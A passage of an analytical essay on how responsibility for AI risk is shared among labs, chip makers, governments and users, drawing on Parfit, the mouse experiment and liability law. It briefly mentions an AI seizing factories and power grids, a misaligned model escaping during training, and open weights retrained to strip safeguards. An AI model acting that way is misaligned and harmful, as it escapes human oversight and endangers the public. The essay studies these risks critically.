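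Racing to gain time for safety research also uses up that time. A lab that gains a month's lead by bringing dangerous AI forward by a year has a month for safety research, but everyone else loses eleven months. Racing makes sense only if careless labs would have built dangerous AI almost as early without the competition.

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's stock market launch, the Center for AI Safety and many other signatories rejected the company's position in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They object that Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". They call the company "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories by November 24, including the climate campaigner Bill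 McKibben and two philosophers who have written about responsibility for harm, Jeff McMahan and Christopher Kutz.

Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's three charges: Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, it dropped its commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. These are good reasons to doubt Anthropic's motives, especially since the launch raised more than $81 billion. But they don't settle whether the world would be safer without the company, because a developer with bad motives can still be the more careful of two. Some of the signatories want AI companies to build as fast as possible, so the signatories' agreement about Anthropic is little guide to what it should do instead.

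### Stopping together

The claim that a lab would stop if the others did is the most sympathetic form of the excuse and the easiest to test. Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma a lab would keep racing even if the others stopped. Suppose a lab has one rival and values the outcome at 1 if both race, 3 if both stop and 0 if it stops alone. If it values racing alone at 4, it will race whatever the rival does, and break any agreement to stop that it can get away with breaking.

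A lab that is really afraid of the technology might give racing alone a value of only 2. If p is the probability that its rival will stop, stopping is then worth 3p on average and racing is worth

2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p,

so the lab should stop whenever p is above 1/2. Economists call this an assurance game. The lab doesn't need a reason to prefer safety, because it already has one, but it does need to trust its rival.

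Trust is much easier to establish in a small group. If a pause works only when every rival joins, an even chance of success with four rivals requires each to be about 84% likely to stop (0.84⁴ ≈ 1/2). With a hundred rivals, each must be 99.3% likely to stop, and with a billion, almost 100%. Five chief executives can also telephone one another, and their employees can report cheating. A driver who wants everyone to drive less has no similar way to coordinate with other drivers or check on them, so "I would stop if everyone else did" is a better excuse for a driver than for an AI company.

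Oil producers fall in between. In April 2020, when demand collapsed during the pandemic, Saudi Arabia, Russia and about twenty other countries agreed to support the price by cutting production by 9.7 million barrels a day, roughly a tenth of the world's supply. Producers who can coordinate cuts to make money can't easily claim that it's impossible to do so to protect the climate.

AI companies face real obstacles to slowing down. Competition law may prevent rivals from agreeing to do so without a government's permission, and American companies fear that Chinese ones would overtake them, partly by releasing models that anyone can download. A lot of money is also at stake. Axios estimates that about 40% of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

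The leading companies have said publicly that they want to go slower. Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June 2026. In July, Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the employees' petition. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably when Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a slowdown in September. Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. That is a reason for somebody else to set the terms, but not for Amodei's rivals to keep racing if they agree with him about the danger.

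A lab could also test its rivals' sincerity by stopping first. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposes that one company stop its capabilities research on its own terms, move the staff to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody follows. The company would risk a few months of its lead, much less than it would lose by shutting down. Irving accepts that a conditional pause is harder to manage than it sounds, because the company would have to interpret ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions. OpenAI suspended training for eleven days in September, which shows that a company can stop briefly without an agreement, although it stopped to fix its own safeguards and not to persuade anyone else.

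In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he isn't sure whether it can be right to build superintelligence because you would do it more safely than your competitors. But he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Someone who says "I can't stop unless they do" should therefore be putting a great deal of effort into getting their competitors to stop.

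By this standard, the Center for AI Safety's allegation about lobbying may be more serious than its complaint about the dropped promise. A company that weakened safety bills would have helped preserve the competition it cites as its reason for racing. Amodei says Anthropic has always advocated well-considered regulation, even when critics accused it of trying to capture the regulators. The specific changes Anthropic asked legislators to make would be better evidence than either side's description.

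## AI risks with many contributors

Only a few executives approve new AI models, but some of the danger from AI depends on what everyone else does with the models afterwards. If every leading AI company stopped training new models tomorrow, more than a billion people would still be using the existing ones, including employers replacing workers and criminals misusing them.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

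*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could end civilisation or permanently ruin its prospects. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a superintelligent system taking over the world's factories and power grids to pursue a goal its makers gave it. An accumulative catastrophe results from many smaller disruptions that weaken society until another shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases.

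Her example is set in 2040, by which time AI has worn society down in five ways:

- **Manipulation.** Personalised propaganda and fake videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals break into household devices, small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell real documents from fake ones.
- **Surveillance.** Democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people have stopped trusting institutions.
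- **Economic instability.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth.
- **Lost rights.** People censor themselves, and AI profiling singles some of them out unfairly.

An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Faults in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with crises at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

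A small group could have carried out the cyberattack, and its decision would resemble the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. But in a healthier society, the same attack would have been a terrible crime that civilisation survived. The attackers wanted society to collapse, and they could bring that about because advertisers, employers, ministries and software companies had been weakening it for years, mostly for ordinary reasons.

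One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks can spread around the world, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it is poor evidence that recovery would be impossible. Her scenario is therefore more plausible as a global catastrophe than as a permanent one.

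This kind of AI risk also differs from climate change in having no common unit of measurement like a tonne of carbon dioxide. Nobody can add the harm from a fake video to the harm from a lost job and calculate each contributor's share of the total. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need methods for working out how such risks combine. Until they have them, it will be much harder to establish how much one company or ministry contributed than to establish Chevron's share of emissions.

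### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over more of the work in each. They argue that this could happen without a cyberattack or other triggering event.

Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, as Scarry observed about war. If AI can do the work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to care what people want. People's losses of influence in different areas can also reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI gain political influence, and people may come to see further reliance on AI as natural if it produces most of their culture.

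Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 1,000 companies can gain $5 million a year by replacing its staff with AI, but that each replacement costs all 1,000 companies $10,000 a year because people without wages buy less. One company acting alone comes out $4.99 million ahead. If they all do it, each ends up with

$5,000,000 − 1,000 × $10,000 = −$5,000,000.

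A company that refused to join would lose even more, $9.99 million, so none has a reason to refuse alone. Similarly, a driver gets the whole benefit of a trip but bears almost none of its climate damage.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and the result of many agents' actions. It concludes that much of the risk management must happen downstream, by controlling how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs. Governments are better placed to do this than AI developers.

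Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose influence unless the AI were also misaligned. If people stop earning wages, income will go to the owners of capital, who are also people, and governments can tax it. Only dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies. With truthful AI advisers, they should foresee their own loss of power and agree to prevent it. Davidson therefore thinks it more likely that a few people will end up with nearly all the power, whether or not they planned it.

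If he is right, many people would contribute to the outcome, but a few could have prevented it and would benefit from it. Their position would be morally worse than an oil executive's, because the executive has to live in the same warming world as everyone else.

Defenders of the original argument reply that people who are formally in charge can lose their real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. The comparison only partly supports their reply, because British kings lost much of their power visibly, through civil war and revolution.

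Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives us time to respond as it emerges. That time helps only if people can agree to act, and climate change is a discouraging precedent, since Exxon's managers were already reading about it in 1982.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit's group include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, as if the public would watch passively. He expects organised resistance, and mentions the English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812 and the screenwriters who demanded protection from AI in 2023.

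The criticism is fair, but strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world where employers no longer need workers. Workers and voters probably have more control over gradual disempowerment now than they will later, although its effects are harder to foresee now.

### From chip makers to users

In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) regard AI as an especially severe case of the problem of many hands. They distinguish four meanings of "responsible": causing something, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible.

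The suggested test for causing something is broad. A cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that together guarantee the outcome but wouldn't without that element. Suppose twelve guests stand on a balcony that collapses under ten people. Any ten of them are a sufficient set, and each guest is a necessary element of some such set. All twelve are therefore causes, even though removing any one of them wouldn't have prevented the collapse. By this test, a chip designer and a paying customer may both help to cause what an AI model does. The test doesn't rank them, so we need to know what each controls and could foresee.

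| Contributor | What they control | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of AI companies | Their own work, and whether to object, resign or warn the public | Often as much as the executives, including unpublished test results |
| Chip makers and data centres | Who can buy or rent computing power | That customers are building frontier AI, but not what a given model will do |
| Investors | Whether a company can afford its next model | The dangers that its leaders describe in public |
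| Governments | Laws, export rules and their own use of AI | What experts and companies tell them, and more if they demand it |
| Businesses that deploy models | Which tasks to hand over, and whether a person checks the results | Likely failures in their own field, if they run tests |
| Users | Their own requests, and how far they trust the answers | Obvious misuse, but few of the wider effects |

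Some of these groups are smaller than the group of AI developers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the effective number of contributors at that stage is one. ASML could eventually slow every AI company by refusing to sell. But a refusal would also slow the production of phones and medical scanners, and it couldn't stop a dangerous model while allowing a safe one. An AI company's chief executive, by contrast, can cancel a particular training run.

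Jedlička borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which inventors open a door and other people decide whether to walk through it. People who want to go through may also hire someone to open it. Investors and governments do this when they pay for more powerful AI, so they can't treat the result as something technology companies handed to them.

Businesses that deploy models are easy to overlook. A hospital that lets a model decide which patients to see first has chosen the task, knows the patients and can keep a nurse in charge. The developer may not know that the hospital is using its model this way. If a patient dies because nobody caught an obvious mistake by the model, the hospital's managers may deserve more blame than the developer.

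### Publishing a model's weights

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. After this single decision to publish, many people decide how the model is used.

On October 23, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to a model called Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot could change its mind before publishing the weights, but afterward it could not recall the copies, just as a president cannot recall a launched missile. A company that keeps its weights private can ban a dangerous customer or withdraw the model, but someone with their own copy can retrain it to ignore its safeguards.

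The developer can't know who will misuse the model but can be fairly sure that somebody will. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people download it and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of using it for a serious crime. We should expect ten criminals, and the chance that there are none is

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.005%.

Each criminal is to blame for choosing to commit a crime, and that choice reduces the developer's responsibility without eliminating it. The developer still gave the same tool to a million strangers, knowing roughly what would follow. Whether this was reckless depends on how much the model adds to what criminals could already do, and on what everyone else gains from it.

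Open weights can bring large benefits. Researchers can study the models directly, and businesses and governments with their own copies depend less on a few companies. Open weights can therefore reduce the concentration of power that Davidson worries about, but they can also make misuse harder to stop.

Open models are close behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026, meaning that closed models had first reached its level about three months earlier. Amazon's open model Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI estimates from an index of many tests that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

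A closed developer's safeguards may therefore keep a dangerous ability from the general public for only a few months, but that can be enough time to prepare. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on how an open model can use published security fixes to work out attacks before people receive the update. Software makers who knew this was coming could have shortened the time between publishing a fix and getting it to users.

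The gap also affects what open developers can foresee. A developer who releases an open model three months after a closed one reached the same level can look at how people used the closed model in the meantime. That developer has less excuse for failing to anticipate how the open model will be used than the company that reached that level first.

### What 272 experts think

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

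The experts scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received a median score of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies for most of them. Members of the public affected by AI usually received 2 or 3, and users received a moderate score at most. Companies that provide computing power and data scored comparatively low. The experts agreed about developers' responsibility most often when the risk was malicious use or a failure of the AI system itself.

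The vulnerability ratings were almost the reverse. Users and the public scored 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, while the providers of computing power and data mostly scored 2. One expert wrote that affected people lack "the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks.

The list includes slow, widespread problems such as unemployment and lost trust. The experts gave developers high scores on nearly everything on the list, which suggests they didn't think having millions of other contributors excused developers from responsibility.

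Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, and asked for a single score. The scores therefore don't measure blame, and we can't tell whether developers scored highly for causing the risks or for being able to reduce them. The low scores for computing companies may reflect a moral view about distant causes more than a judgment about what those companies could do. The experts chose to take part in a survey about AI risk, and 79% came from Europe or North America.

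They also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. For five risks the chance stayed above 10% even if companies and governments took pragmatic precautions:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with precautions |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% |
| Environmental harm | 12% |
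| Inequality and unemployment | 11% |
| Concentration of power | 11% |

The last three have many contributors and tend to build up gradually. AI specialists evidently consider accumulative harms a serious concern alongside the dramatic ones, though they may exaggerate such risks, and $100 billion is a low threshold for a global catastrophe.

According to Saeri and colleagues, spreading responsibility widely lets several groups each provide a layer of protection, but it may also mean that nobody accepts responsibility. They recommend leaving the main responsibility with developers and governments, and treating other people's precautions as extra layers.

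### Blaming users

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, warn against blaming individual users for AI's harms. Fans criticised Taylor Swift for allegedly using AI in a music video, and other people have urged users to save energy by not thanking chatbots. Maitra and colleagues compare these complaints to criticising the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles. They argue that such criticism draws attention away from companies and governments, which could do much more about the problem.

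They think AI companies encourage this. ChatGPT carries a notice that it can make mistakes and that people should check important information. But one study found that AI assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, and they do so in a confident tone. Companion apps remind lonely users that they aren't talking to a real person, although their makers designed the apps to feel like one.

A warning transfers responsibility only to people who can reasonably act on it. Lawyers can look up a case before citing it in court, and Maitra and colleagues agree that judges have rightly punished lawyers who cited cases invented by AI. Someone who gets the news from an AI assistant can't check every sentence, and would gain little from the assistant if they had to. A lonely teenager who has grown attached to a companion app may be the person least able to act on a warning about it.

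Their claim that blaming individuals crowds out political action is partly about public attention. They cite studies of the climate debate in which stories about personal and systemic responsibility competed for space. If they are right, newspapers have a good reason to write about regulation rather than individuals such as Taylor Swift. But this doesn't show that users have done nothing wrong, just as Kemp's evidence about oil companies didn't show that drivers were blameless. A user can deserve some blame without the company deserving any less.

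Maitra and colleagues accept that users bear some responsibility. The case for holding users responsible is strongest when they control what happens and can easily foresee the harm. A man who asks a model to help him stalk his former wife is fully responsible for stalking her, even if the developer should have done more to prevent it. The same is true of someone who spreads a fake video of a politician the night before an election.

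The case for individual responsibility is much weaker for ordinary use of AI. Asking a chatbot to rewrite a letter may very slightly increase the chance that people come to depend on AI and institutions become indifferent to them, but nobody can be sure that it does, or by how much. Someone who drives for pleasure at least knows that burning petrol warms the planet. The person using the chatbot also gets something useful, so there is usually nothing to blame them for.

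### Launches and emissions

Some of the worst AI risks do resemble a nuclear launch, because a few people could prevent them by deciding differently. For example, a misaligned model could escape during training, or a company could release a model that helps a terrorist create a pandemic. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, like a launch, although the developer usually hopes it will cause no harm.

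Deliberate misuse is more like burning a litre of petrol, in that more than one party could have prevented the harm. The developer could have refused to supply the model, or the criminal could have refused to misuse it, though the developer's refusal would have prevented the harm only if no other model would have served the criminal equally well.

Unemployment, distrust and gradual disempowerment are closer to emissions. They come from many separate choices, most of which are reasonable on their own, and cancelling one model might barely affect them. But even these slow risks have a more concentrated source than climate change does, because a handful of companies make the models behind these choices, while about 80 effective producers supply the world's fossil fuels.

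A company that runs a closed AI model can change the model's behaviour for every customer within days, whereas an oil company such as Aramco has no control over petrol once a driver has bought it. The AI company could make a companion app less manipulative or stop an assistant from giving overconfident answers. But it couldn't make employers rehire the people they had replaced with AI, and once a model's weights are public, nobody can change all the copies.

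## Whether blame shrinks as contributors multiply

A driver, a chatbot user and a factory owner who replaces staff with AI can all say that billions of other people are involved. They also know less than a president or a chief executive, have more ordinary motives and usually do less harm. To find out whether the number of contributors matters in itself, we therefore need cases like those the British philosopher Derek Parfit invented, in which that number changes but the total harm, the motives and the knowledge stay the same.

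### A thousand torturers

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes three cases.

- **The Bad Old Days.** A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, who begin each day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times on a machine attached to one victim. No single turn makes a difference the victim can notice, but by the end the pain is severe.
- **The Harmless Torturers.** Each torturer now presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims end up in the same severe pain, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse.
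- **The Single Torturer.** Only one torturer comes to work. From natural causes, the victims are already in about as much pain as five hundred turns would produce. He knows this, and presses the button once.

The Bad Old Days and the Harmless Torturers differ only in who hurts whom. In the Bad Old Days, each torturer gives all 1,000 turns to one victim, and no two torturers share a victim. In the Harmless Torturers, each torturer gives one turn to each of the 1,000 victims. Each torturer still gives 1,000 turns and each victim still receives 1,000, but the effective number of contributors to each victim's pain rises from 1 to 1,000.

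Parfit concludes that each Harmless Torturer acts just as wrongly as he did in the Bad Old Days, and offers two explanations. The first is that, if pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, each torturer inflicts a thousand tiny pains that add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one person. The second is that the torturers together cause terrible suffering, and it is wrong for each of them to knowingly join in.

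The case of the Single Torturer shows how these explanations differ. His act has the same effect as one press among a thousand, but nobody is acting with him. If a Harmless Torturer acts wrongly because of the total pain he inflicts, the Single Torturer does too. If a Harmless Torturer acts wrongly because he is part of a group, the Single Torturer may be innocent. Parfit is inclined to think the Single Torturer acts wrongly, but knows that many people disagree, so he prefers to rely on the group explanation.

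Parfit's inclination seems right. Someone who secretly takes a penny from each of a million bank accounts has stolen £10,000, even if none of the owners notices and nobody else is stealing. The only reason to treat the Single Torturer differently is that pain might not add up the way money does.

### Whether tiny pains add up

Suppose that no single turn of the switch makes a victim's pain any worse. Then the pain after one turn is no worse than at the start, the pain after two turns is no worse than after one, and so on. After a thousand turns the pain would be no worse than at the start, but the victim is in agony. Parfit thinks the initial supposition is false, because people can be slightly wrong about how much they mind a pain, so it can get worse without their noticing. Someone who disagrees has to say that the pain can be no worse after each turn than before it, yet much worse after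 a thousand turns than at the start. In that case, we still have to judge the turns together.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, addresses the problem for consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results. They can condemn an act only if it makes a difference, and a Harmless Torturer's act doesn't seem to make one. Kagan responds by imagining that the victim is asked after every turn how bad the pain is. The last answer will differ from the first, so the answer must change after some turn, and that turn makes a noticeable difference. A torturer who doesn't know where his turn falls in the sequence has some chance of causing the change. The torture therefore fits the threshold model that Norcross applied to chickens.

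Nefsky replied to Kagan that the victim's answer can change even when the feeling hasn't noticeably changed. "Severe" is a vague word, like "bald" or "heap", so a victim who has to start using it somewhere might do so at turn 430 on Monday and turn 510 on Tuesday, without either turn feeling different from the one before.

Kagan's argument can survive without a fixed turning point. Let q(k) be the probability that a victim would call the pain severe after k turns. It rises from 0 at the start to 1 after a thousand turns, so the average turn raises it by 1/1,000. Each torturer affects a thousand victims, which gives

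1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

extra victim, on average, who calls the pain severe. Nefsky could answer that such reports are reliable at the extremes and arbitrary in the middle. That is possible, and it's a good reason to have Parfit's group explanation in reserve. Nefsky doesn't acquit the torturers either. She calls such cases the Problem of Collective Harm, and thinks people can help to bring about a harm without making a difference to it.

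Unlike the torturers, a driver gets something worthwhile out of the trip. In one version of the case, from Nefsky, each torturer also gains a clearly noticeable benefit by adding a barely noticeable pain. Each press can then seem worthwhile even though the combined result is horrific. Chappell replies in *When is inefficacy objectionable* that we should ask whether the benefit really outweighs the extra pain. If it does, a thousand such presses are also worthwhile; otherwise, each press was wrong from the start.

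Parfit applies the same reasoning to traffic. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand people by two seconds each, or about 33 minutes in total. If driving saves the commuter only ten minutes, the trip does more harm than good. He also points out that we would condemn someone who saved money by leaving an exhaust filter broken if all the fumes went to one neighbour, but many people see nothing wrong with it when the fumes spread over a city.

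His explanation is that our moral habits come from small communities. In a village, anyone who did a lot of harm hurt somebody badly enough to be resented, so people could reasonably assume that an act nobody resented was harmless. That assumption fails when one person can slightly affect millions. This convincingly explains why emissions feel innocent, though it doesn't establish how much harm they do.

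The puzzle about unnoticeable pain matters more for the slow harms of AI, such as a gradual loss of trust, than for a Sunday drive. The drive's emissions have a small chance of killing someone, whereas with slow harms there may be no moment when anyone is clearly worse off.

Even if a torturer is no less guilty when there are many others, their number may affect what we may do to stop him. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* argues that it sometimes seems permissible to kill someone who would otherwise inflict a tiny harm on each of a great many people, depending partly on what other people are doing. This makes sense if a rescuer has only one bullet. Shooting a torturer in the Bad Old Days would spare one victim a day of agony, but shooting a Harmless Torturer would leave all thousand victims in almost exactly the same pain.

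### Slices of blame

People often treat the blame for a harm as a fixed amount, so that each additional culprit leaves less for the others. Sandberg (2011), in *My Emissions Make No Difference*, shows what this could mean for the climate. If a billion drivers together destroy two billion lives, dividing the blame equally makes each driver responsible for two of them.

Sandberg rejects this method using two examples, which Parfit adapted from the philosopher Donald Regan, about a hundred trapped miners. Saving them takes four rescuers, and you could be one.

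| | Someone else would take your place | Nobody else would take your place |
|---|---|---|
| Your equal share if you join | 25 miners | 25 miners |
| Extra miners saved because you join | 0 | 100 |
| Miners you could save alone elsewhere | 10 | 50 |
| What equal shares recommend | Join, so ten people die needlessly | Go elsewhere, so a hundred die and you save fifty |

Dividing credit equally among rescuers leads to the wrong choice in both cases, because it gives too much credit to a rescuer whom someone else would have replaced and too little to one who is indispensable.

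Equal shares are a bad way to assign blame afterwards, as well as a bad guide to action. Suppose ten people want a man dead and kill him by pulling a lever so stiff that it takes all ten of them. Equal shares would make each guilty of a tenth of a murder. If the lever needed a thousand people, each would be guilty of only a thousandth, even though each intended to kill the man and could have saved him by letting go.

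The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that a person's responsibility depends on what they did, knew and intended, and doesn't fall because other people are also responsible. Someone can be wholly responsible for something without being solely responsible for it.

This is the better view, but it has to allow for cases in which people contribute less. Suppose two factories, unaware of each other, each release half of a lethal dose of poison into a well. Each seems less responsible for the resulting death than a factory that released the whole dose. But its responsibility would seem equally reduced if the other half had seeped out of natural rock. Each factory is less responsible because it contributed less, whether or not anyone else is to blame.

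Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility falls between these views. Each voter's degree is lower in a lopsided vote, but only because no single voter was close to being decisive. If a motion passes by 100 votes to 99, each of the 100 voters in the majority has a degree of 1, the same as the only voter in a 1–0 decision. Chockler and Halpern admit that responsibility may still seem more spread out in the larger vote.

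In 2013 the psychologists David Lagnado, Tobias Gerstenberg and Ro'i Zultan described team challenges to people and asked how responsible individual players were for the results. The ratings depended on how close a player had come to changing the result and how important that player had seemed to the team's success before anyone played. So people do assign a player less responsibility when teammates' failures would have made the team fail anyway, but this is different from dividing responsibility equally among the players.

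The judgments in the experiment were about games, where little matters except who made a difference. Blame in real life is more complicated. Lagnado and Gerstenberg's *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* begins with Bobby McDonald, who tied for a city council seat in Kentucky with 669 votes. His wife hadn't voted, and her vote would presumably have won him the seat, but he didn't blame her. She worked nights and was training as a nurse, and when she rang him ten minutes before the polls closed, he told her not to bother.

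### Eight people and eight mice

People may behave worse in a group if they think sharing blame reduces their own. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*. They offered 124 people, mostly students, a choice between €10 and saving a healthy young mouse that could live about two more years. All of them had watched a video of the gassing procedure, and anyone who took the money agreed to have the mouse killed that way.

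Another 128 people made the same choice in groups of eight, with eight mice per group. The members of each group chose at the same time, without knowing what the others were doing. Each person still received €10 for choosing to kill and nothing for refusing, but if even one chose to kill, all eight mice died.

| | Chose to kill | Mice that died |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 46.0% | 46% |
| Deciding in groups of eight | 58.6% | 100% |

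(The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, which the participants learned only afterwards.)

Falk and colleagues explain the difference by people's beliefs about whether they were pivotal, meaning that their own choice would decide the outcome. In a group, your refusal saves the mice only if the other seven also refuse. Let p be the probability that they do, and c the amount in euros that the death of eight mice would be worth avoiding to you. Killing gives you 10 − c. Refusing gives you −(1 − p)c, because the mice may die anyway. Killing comes out ahead whenever

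p × c < 10.

Someone certain to be pivotal will kill only if c is below €10, but someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of being pivotal will kill even if c is €99. As this predicts, participants who thought they were unlikely to be pivotal were much more willing to kill.

Most participants overestimated their influence. With 41.4% of people refusing, the chance that seven others all refuse is 0.414⁷, or about 0.2%, but half put it at 10% or more. Falk and colleagues expect that people with more accurate beliefs would behave even worse.

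The deaths of all the mice in the groups are weak evidence that people in groups were more willing to kill. If they had been no more willing than people deciding alone, a group's mice would still have survived only 0.54⁸, or 0.7%, of the time, because one choice to kill was enough to kill all eight. The change in behaviour therefore added few deaths. The rise from 46.0% to 58.6% in the share of people choosing to kill is better evidence of an effect on people's choices. It may understate that effect, because people in groups were deciding about eight mice. Falk and colleagues calculate that only 8.9% of people would have killed eight mice if the decision had been theirs alone, although that figure depends on the assumptions in their model.

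The participants gave their estimates just after deciding, so those who had taken the money may have told themselves afterwards that somebody else would have done it. To check, Falk and colleagues asked 87 outsiders to make the same estimate for a second experiment, and the outsiders' average was close to the participants'. This makes self-serving excuses a less likely general explanation, but it doesn't rule out that selfish people simply expect others to be selfish.

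In that second experiment, people chose between keeping €10 and giving €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled the whole €120 donation, 58.3% did. When the same groups played again, knowing that their first donation had failed, the share keeping the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

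Other groups chose one after another, and each person could see what the earlier ones had done. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of those who followed took the money. Among the people who went first, only 43.3% took it in the first round, not significantly more than among people deciding alone. AI companies also act one after another and can see what their rivals do, so the first to release a dangerous kind of model may give the others an excuse to do the same, in addition to the risk its own model adds.

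The experiment shows how people behave when they think they aren't pivotal, not how much blame they deserve. Parfit would say that the people who chose to kill in each group killed the mice together, because he thinks the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. If three of the eight took the money, those three are that smallest group. A participant who took €10 because "someone else will do it anyway" may have been right, but their choice also made that true for everyone else in the group.

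### What courts do with several wrongdoers

Compensation, unlike blame, comes in a fixed amount. A victim who has lost $9 million is owed $9 million, however many people caused the loss, so whatever one wrongdoer pays reduces what the others owe. The idea that blame is divided like a cake may appeal to people partly because they confuse how much wrongdoers should pay with how much blame they deserve.

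Courts have two main ways of assigning liability when several wrongdoers contribute to the same harm. Under one, joint and several liability, each wrongdoer who helped to cause an indivisible injury is liable to the victim for the whole amount. Suppose three companies carelessly pollute a lake, causing $9 million of damage, and two go bankrupt. The victim can collect all $9 million from the third, but never more than $9 million in total. If the other two were still solvent, the company that paid could demand contributions from them.

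The rule puts the risk that one wrongdoer is bankrupt on the others rather than on the victim, but it can be harsh on someone rich who played a small part. Many American states have therefore restricted it, often by letting minor contributors pay only their own shares.

Market-share liability deals with a different problem, in which nobody can tell which wrongdoer hurt which victim. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors prescribed a drug called DES to prevent miscarriages. Some of their patients' daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and few of the daughters could find out whose pills their mothers had taken decades earlier. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California allowed them to recover damages from each company in proportion to its market share, unless the company could prove it hadn't made the pills in question.

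The market-share rule can be unfair in one case but fair over many. Suppose a company sold 20% of the pills and a thousand women each suffered $1 million of harm. The company probably injured about 200 of them, causing $200 million of harm. Under the rule, it pays each of the thousand women $200,000, which is also $200 million in total.

In 1989 New York's highest court ruled that a company that had sold the drug DES for use in pregnancy had to pay damages in proportion to its share of the national market, even if it could prove that the plaintiff's mother had taken another company's pills. The court was making companies pay for the risk they had imposed on the public, not for injuries they had caused the plaintiff.

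Carbon dioxide resembles DES in that nobody can trace a flood to one company's coal. The Carbon Majors data supply the shares that a market-share rule would need. But a DES pill injured a woman by itself, whereas every producer's emissions add to the same warming. That is more like the polluted lake, and joint and several liability would let a flooded town recover all its damages from Chevron, though neither rule measures how culpable Chevron is.

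### Companies and crowds

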